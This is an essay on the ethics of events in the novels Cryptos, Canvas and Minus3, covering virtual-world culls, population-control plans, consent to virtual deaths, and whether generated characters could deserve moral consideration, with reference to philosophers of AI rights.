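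The obvious defence is that nobody really dies. A burned elf wakes up in a capsule and can spend the afternoon in another world. People who visit a fantasy world also expect monsters, and some seek out much worse. In Cretaceous, hardly anyone survives for more than two days. On a typical visit in *Canvas*, people go there briefly to be eaten by a Tyrannosaurus, then go to the carnival in Venice. Jana is also subject to her own rules, and one of her demons kills her later that day.

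This defence justifies the pain better than it justifies the loss of a pass. Someone who goes to Macandor for adventure has accepted the risk of meeting a demon, but these demons are there to evict people. Elves founded the city of Zaina three months ago, and the ones who burn can't go back to it. The loss isn't trivial, since a year later residents trade a pass to Macandor for five to seven others. Jana could also have tried adding land first, which would have been gentler. She wonders about adding a swamp, more caves or a desert while the demons are attacking. So the cull looks like a wrong, though a small one.

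She needs the percentages on her screen, even though they make elves look like surplus stock. Nobody could look after everyone in a whole world by name, and she learns about the dropouts in Kerrybrook from the same statistics. The problem is that they don't show her what happens in a capsule after a death.

### When the dead don't wake up

Jana's defence relies on a fact that death by exit makes false. If a marked resident had been in Zaina that morning, her demon would have killed a human being. That resident would have died at the next reality stop anyway unless somebody closed the exits in time, as Tivon's group did for Jana, but the demon would have taken away that chance. The blame for this setting lies with her employer, Mastermind, and hardly with Jana, because Mastermind made every designer's monsters potentially deadly to real people without telling the designers.

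Death by exit fails even low standards for punishment. The victims get no charge and no hearing, although the system contains a whole world for the courts. When the company later marks Monty, who sells pottery in his virtual London and has done nothing, it is threatening him to get at his sister rather than punishing anyone.

In judging the withheld flood warnings, it matters that the company had made the residents helpless. Withholding them may look milder because a storm does the killing, and most people think it less bad to let someone die than to kill them. But someone asleep in an ordinary house may smell smoke or hear the water, while a resident smells the sea air of Kerrybrook. According to Kanov, only a few people in Mastermind's management know where the residents' bodies are. A company that has taken over people's senses is in much the same position as an anaesthetist, who can't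 leave halfway through an operation and then blame the illness if the patient dies.

Tivon's group saves few people with its warnings, but it has to trace residents one at a time. Mastermind controls the whole system, so the group's poor results would be a weak excuse for not warning people. In *Canvas*, Kerrybrook's horoscope can tell residents about a storm front near their depot, or about their own unusual blood pressure. The makers of these worlds seem to have accepted a duty of care once. Long before Jana was born, somebody sealed FunFair, an old fairground world, apparently because visitors had come out with irregular heartbeats, delusions and panic attacks.

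At the opening of Minus3, Gregor Faber gives a reason for letting people die on a much larger scale. Poznanski's synopsis has only the outline of his speech. Filled in, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. Earth can't give ten billion people a decent life, and the floods and deserts are still spreading.
2. It could give seven billion people a decent life.
3. No gentler measure would work in time.
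4. A decent life for seven billion people is better than a wretched one for ten billion.
5. So the planners should bring about the deaths of three billion.

The third step is doubtful. The certificates for having children already provide a way to shrink the population without killing anyone. A planner who needed to save resources could also begin with the Alphas' estates in the green zone, since the residents live on very little.

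Even if the third step were true, the fifth wouldn't follow from the fourth. John Rawls objected in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that utilitarianism treats a society as if it were one person. One person may sensibly accept a painful operation for better years later, but in Faber's plan some people would have the operation and others would have the better years. A determined utilitarian may accept that, but would still need a fair way of choosing the three billion, such as a lottery that included the planners. But Faber's guests are lying in a luxury depot. Jana recalls in *Canvas* that his head of security, Lauritz, regards residents as useless ballast wasting the Alphas' resources. Lauritz can't be acting for the seven billion survivors, because nearly all of them would be residents too.

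Jana's cull resembles Faber's plan. In both, a place is too full, someone in charge picks a percentage, and those who remain have more room. If her eight per cent is tolerable, it is because the people she removes have somewhere else to go.

### The rebels' methods

Jana's own side takes hostages at the opening of Minus3 and threatens to kill three of them. The best justification is that they are defending others. Faber and Lauritz are planning mass killing, there is no government left to stop Mastermind, and the threat is mainly against the people responsible. It is still risky, and it doesn't protect Jana from Lauritz. Her friends don't carry out the threat, and it is unclear from the synopsis whether they ever meant to.

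Theo Faber fits this defence badly. Nothing in the synopsis suggests he helped devise the plan, and he protests when Lauritz has Jana led away. He agrees to run Mastermind only when he can't bear MinusZero any longer, and an agreement made to escape confinement doesn't count for much. A year later, Rick complains that Theo doesn't understand the concept of work, and Tivon remarks that they can't grumble too much because they made him the boss.

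The scientists whom Jana sends to the island have more reason to complain than Theo, because she takes them for their usefulness. This has eased by the time of *Canvas*, when most of the 150 researchers at a recent conference on the island have gone back to their usual worlds.

The group has good reason to hold Lauritz, who is too dangerous to release, but the way it holds him is harder to defend. His villa is comfortable, but the group lets him wake up only twice a week, and the less often people return to their bodies, the worse they feel when they do. The group holds him this way for thirteen months, and nobody mentions a trial in the opening chapters of *Canvas*.

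After he escapes, Jana asks Konrad for an Arreston, a device that sends anyone it is attached to straight to the prison desert of Trokar. Only Mastermind's top management may issue one. Konrad is uneasy, but gives in when she asks whether she should try Olga instead. Before setting out, Jana checks her own profile to make sure nobody has programmed a death by exit, so the new management has apparently not removed that function. The residents are safer than they were, but largely because nicer people now hold the same powers.

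Jana stabs Theo in Sokratia before any of this, when minutes matter and he is in her way. But she already knows about death by exit, and she doesn't know who he is. If Mastermind had marked him, she would have killed him. She probably had a safer way out, because a transfer takes seconds and doing it in front of a stranger is only rude. Kanov calls the stabbing a panic reaction, which seems fair. In *Canvas*, Jana leaves Theo a cheerful message that reminds him of the knife in his belly and asks if it wasn't fun.

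### Paid to be beheaded

The Ambients have at least agreed to what happens to them. Someone who signs on as a French noble knows that the guillotine will hurt. As far as the text shows, nobody needs the points to eat, because everyone gets porridge anyway. Their consent is therefore freer than that of many people in dangerous jobs on the real Earth, who take the risk because they have rent to pay.

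It is less clear that an Ambient can change their mind. Elsie has designed the arena in her Roman world so that nobody can transfer out of the gladiators' cage or off the sand, because, she says, half of them would otherwise run away when they got scared. In medical ethics, by contrast, the Nuremberg Code of 1947 lets a volunteer end an experiment once continuing seems impossible to them. The advert for the old beggar woman in 1412 doesn't mention leaving early. Although the crowd would sometimes miss a beheading, Mastermind could easily let the noble walk away at the foot of the scaffold and forfeit the fifty points.

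Age is another problem. Mastermind has given every resident access to the job market, and Jana mentions no age limit. In the haunted city of Paranormal she meets boys of about sixteen who are taking a break from their school worlds. The others are pushing one boy, Luis, towards a ruined house, though he went first yesterday and still feels sick. The same friends could pressure him to take a job on the gallows.

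All these agreements also rest on the assumption that an execution only wakes people up. Jana has a technician check her capsule and her overall before she risks a virtual death, but a beggar or a pirate presumably has to trust the company.

### If the demons could feel

If the generated figures were conscious, the main moral concern in Jana's opening scene would shift from the elves to the demons. She would have killed every demon in the horde when she removed it before her holiday, because a demon has no body outside Macandor to wake up in.

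The philosophers Schwitzgebel and Garza (2015), in *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences*, start from the premise that if one being deserves more moral consideration than another, there must be some relevant difference between them. They don't think that being artificial is such a difference, so an artificial being like us in every relevant respect would deserve the consideration we owe one another. Chopra (2015) explains in *Schwitzgebel On Our Moral Duties To Artificial Intelligences* that they have in mind a being similar to us in its experience, intelligence and range of emotions. Neither they nor the other writers on artificial minds in this section discuss *Cryptos*, and a fire demon is very different from the being they describe.

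But we can wrong a being that isn't our equal. Witkowski and Schwitzgebel (2024), in *The Ethics of Life as It Could Be*, extend the argument to artificial life-forms, some of which might deserve the kind of consideration we give to other vertebrates. They compare a maker's obligations to those of a pet owner or a parent. The maker of a conscious dinosaur in Cretaceous would probably have obligations closer to a pet owner's.

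Jana's demons might have grounds for complaint even though they would never have lived without her, just as a ten-year-old might if their parents grew tired of them. Schwitzgebel and Garza think we owe more to a being if we made it, and they compare the relation to that of parent and child, or god and creature. Jana is more like the god because, unlike a parent, she chose what her creatures would want. She made them want to find elves to burn, and she decides when they stop existing.

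In MIT Technology Review's *Our Robotic Children* (2015), the science writer objects that parents care for their children from a deep, hormonal impulse, not on principle. A similar impulse makes us kind to things that look like us, so robots would be more likely to benefit from it if they had expressive faces and only four limbs. We give octopuses and their relatives little moral weight, although they are very intelligent.

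This explains why Jana might grieve for the dolphin and not for a demon, but it doesn't show that she owes the demon less. A father who feels nothing for his baby still has to feed it, because he helped to bring it into the world and it can't feed itself. Both reasons would apply to a demon that could feel. The objection also doesn't affect the basic claim not to suffer, which a conscious being can have whether or not its maker owes it anything extra.

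If the figures were conscious, several ordinary features of Mastermind's worlds would need reconsidering. In Safari, one of Lauritz's designs, residents hunt animals from horseback or a jeep. If the animals were conscious, this would be real hunting by people who don't need the meat, and somebody would have made the animals to be shot.

Closing a world would also be serious if its figures were conscious. Mastermind recently moved GoldSilberBronze, a world of permanent Olympic Games, into its archive because nobody had used the pools and running tracks for years. An archive that kept all the figures' data might be like a long sleep for them, provided that somebody restarted them one day, but deleting them would kill them.

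Moving inhabitants to another world might not be enough. McKeown argues in *What do we owe to Novel Synthetic Beings* that consciousness alone doesn't determine what we owe a being, because its body shapes what it can do and what it wants. A Tyrannosaurus moved to Kerrybrook would still be alive, but there would be little for it in a fishing village, and it could endanger the villagers.

A designer might try to avoid all this by building figures that like their fate. In *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom*, Schwitzgebel and Garza (2020) are especially worried about this temptation, and they don't want anyone to create human-grade AI designed to want to sacrifice itself cheerfully for its makers. Mastermind could save a lot of points by generating conscious nobles who looked forward to the guillotine. A paid Ambient can at least turn the job down, but the generated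 noble would be willing only because somebody who wanted a beheading made him that way.

Jana doesn't know whether her figures feel anything, and their behaviour gives her little reason to think they do. Schwitzgebel and Garza recommend caution where different theories of consciousness would lead to very different advice. The philosopher Jeff Sebo argues in *The Moral Circle* (2025) that we should give a being some weight in our decisions if there is a realistic chance that it matters. If Jana came to think there was such a chance, she could archive the demons instead of deleting them, or clear Macandor with a flood, which has no mind. She would also have to consider the energy this would use, which is so scarce that the cooling in her office doesn't start before eleven. The needs of a depot full of people should come before those of a demon, because the people can certainly suffer and the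 demon probably can't.

### Courtesy to game characters

Jess, the polite hero of Nina Scheweling's *Full Dive*, is as considerate to the game's software characters as to the other players, though he has no doubt about what they are. He has taken his brother's place as one of ten people testing the game for the company cy.corp. Kanov notes that Jess takes on side tasks because they seem right to him, though the game doesn't require them. He loses his horse because he won't fight back against one of the software characters. Then wolves attack him, and he has to stay out of the game while his avatar heals.

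If the characters have no inner life, Jess can't be doing them any good. Kant thought that people who are cruel to animals become harder towards other people, and cruelty in games could have a similar effect. Kanov explains Jess's helpfulness as a stable part of his character, which he keeps when he plays. She adds that his courtesy is useful and that role-playing games often reward good behaviour, so he gets something back for his kindness. Other players are less scrupulous. When one steals a horse, some of the group disapprove even though it is only a game.

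The people who need protection in that game turn out to be the players. They have agreed to stay on the company's premises for four weeks and hand over their phones, but at first they can log out whenever they like. Near the end, somebody blocks the exit. One player shouts for the head of the company and looks up at the ceiling, as if he were a giant puppeteer sitting there.

Jess was polite to a beggar in 1412. In Mastermind's worlds that beggar would be Jana, so his manners would be more useful there than in his own game.
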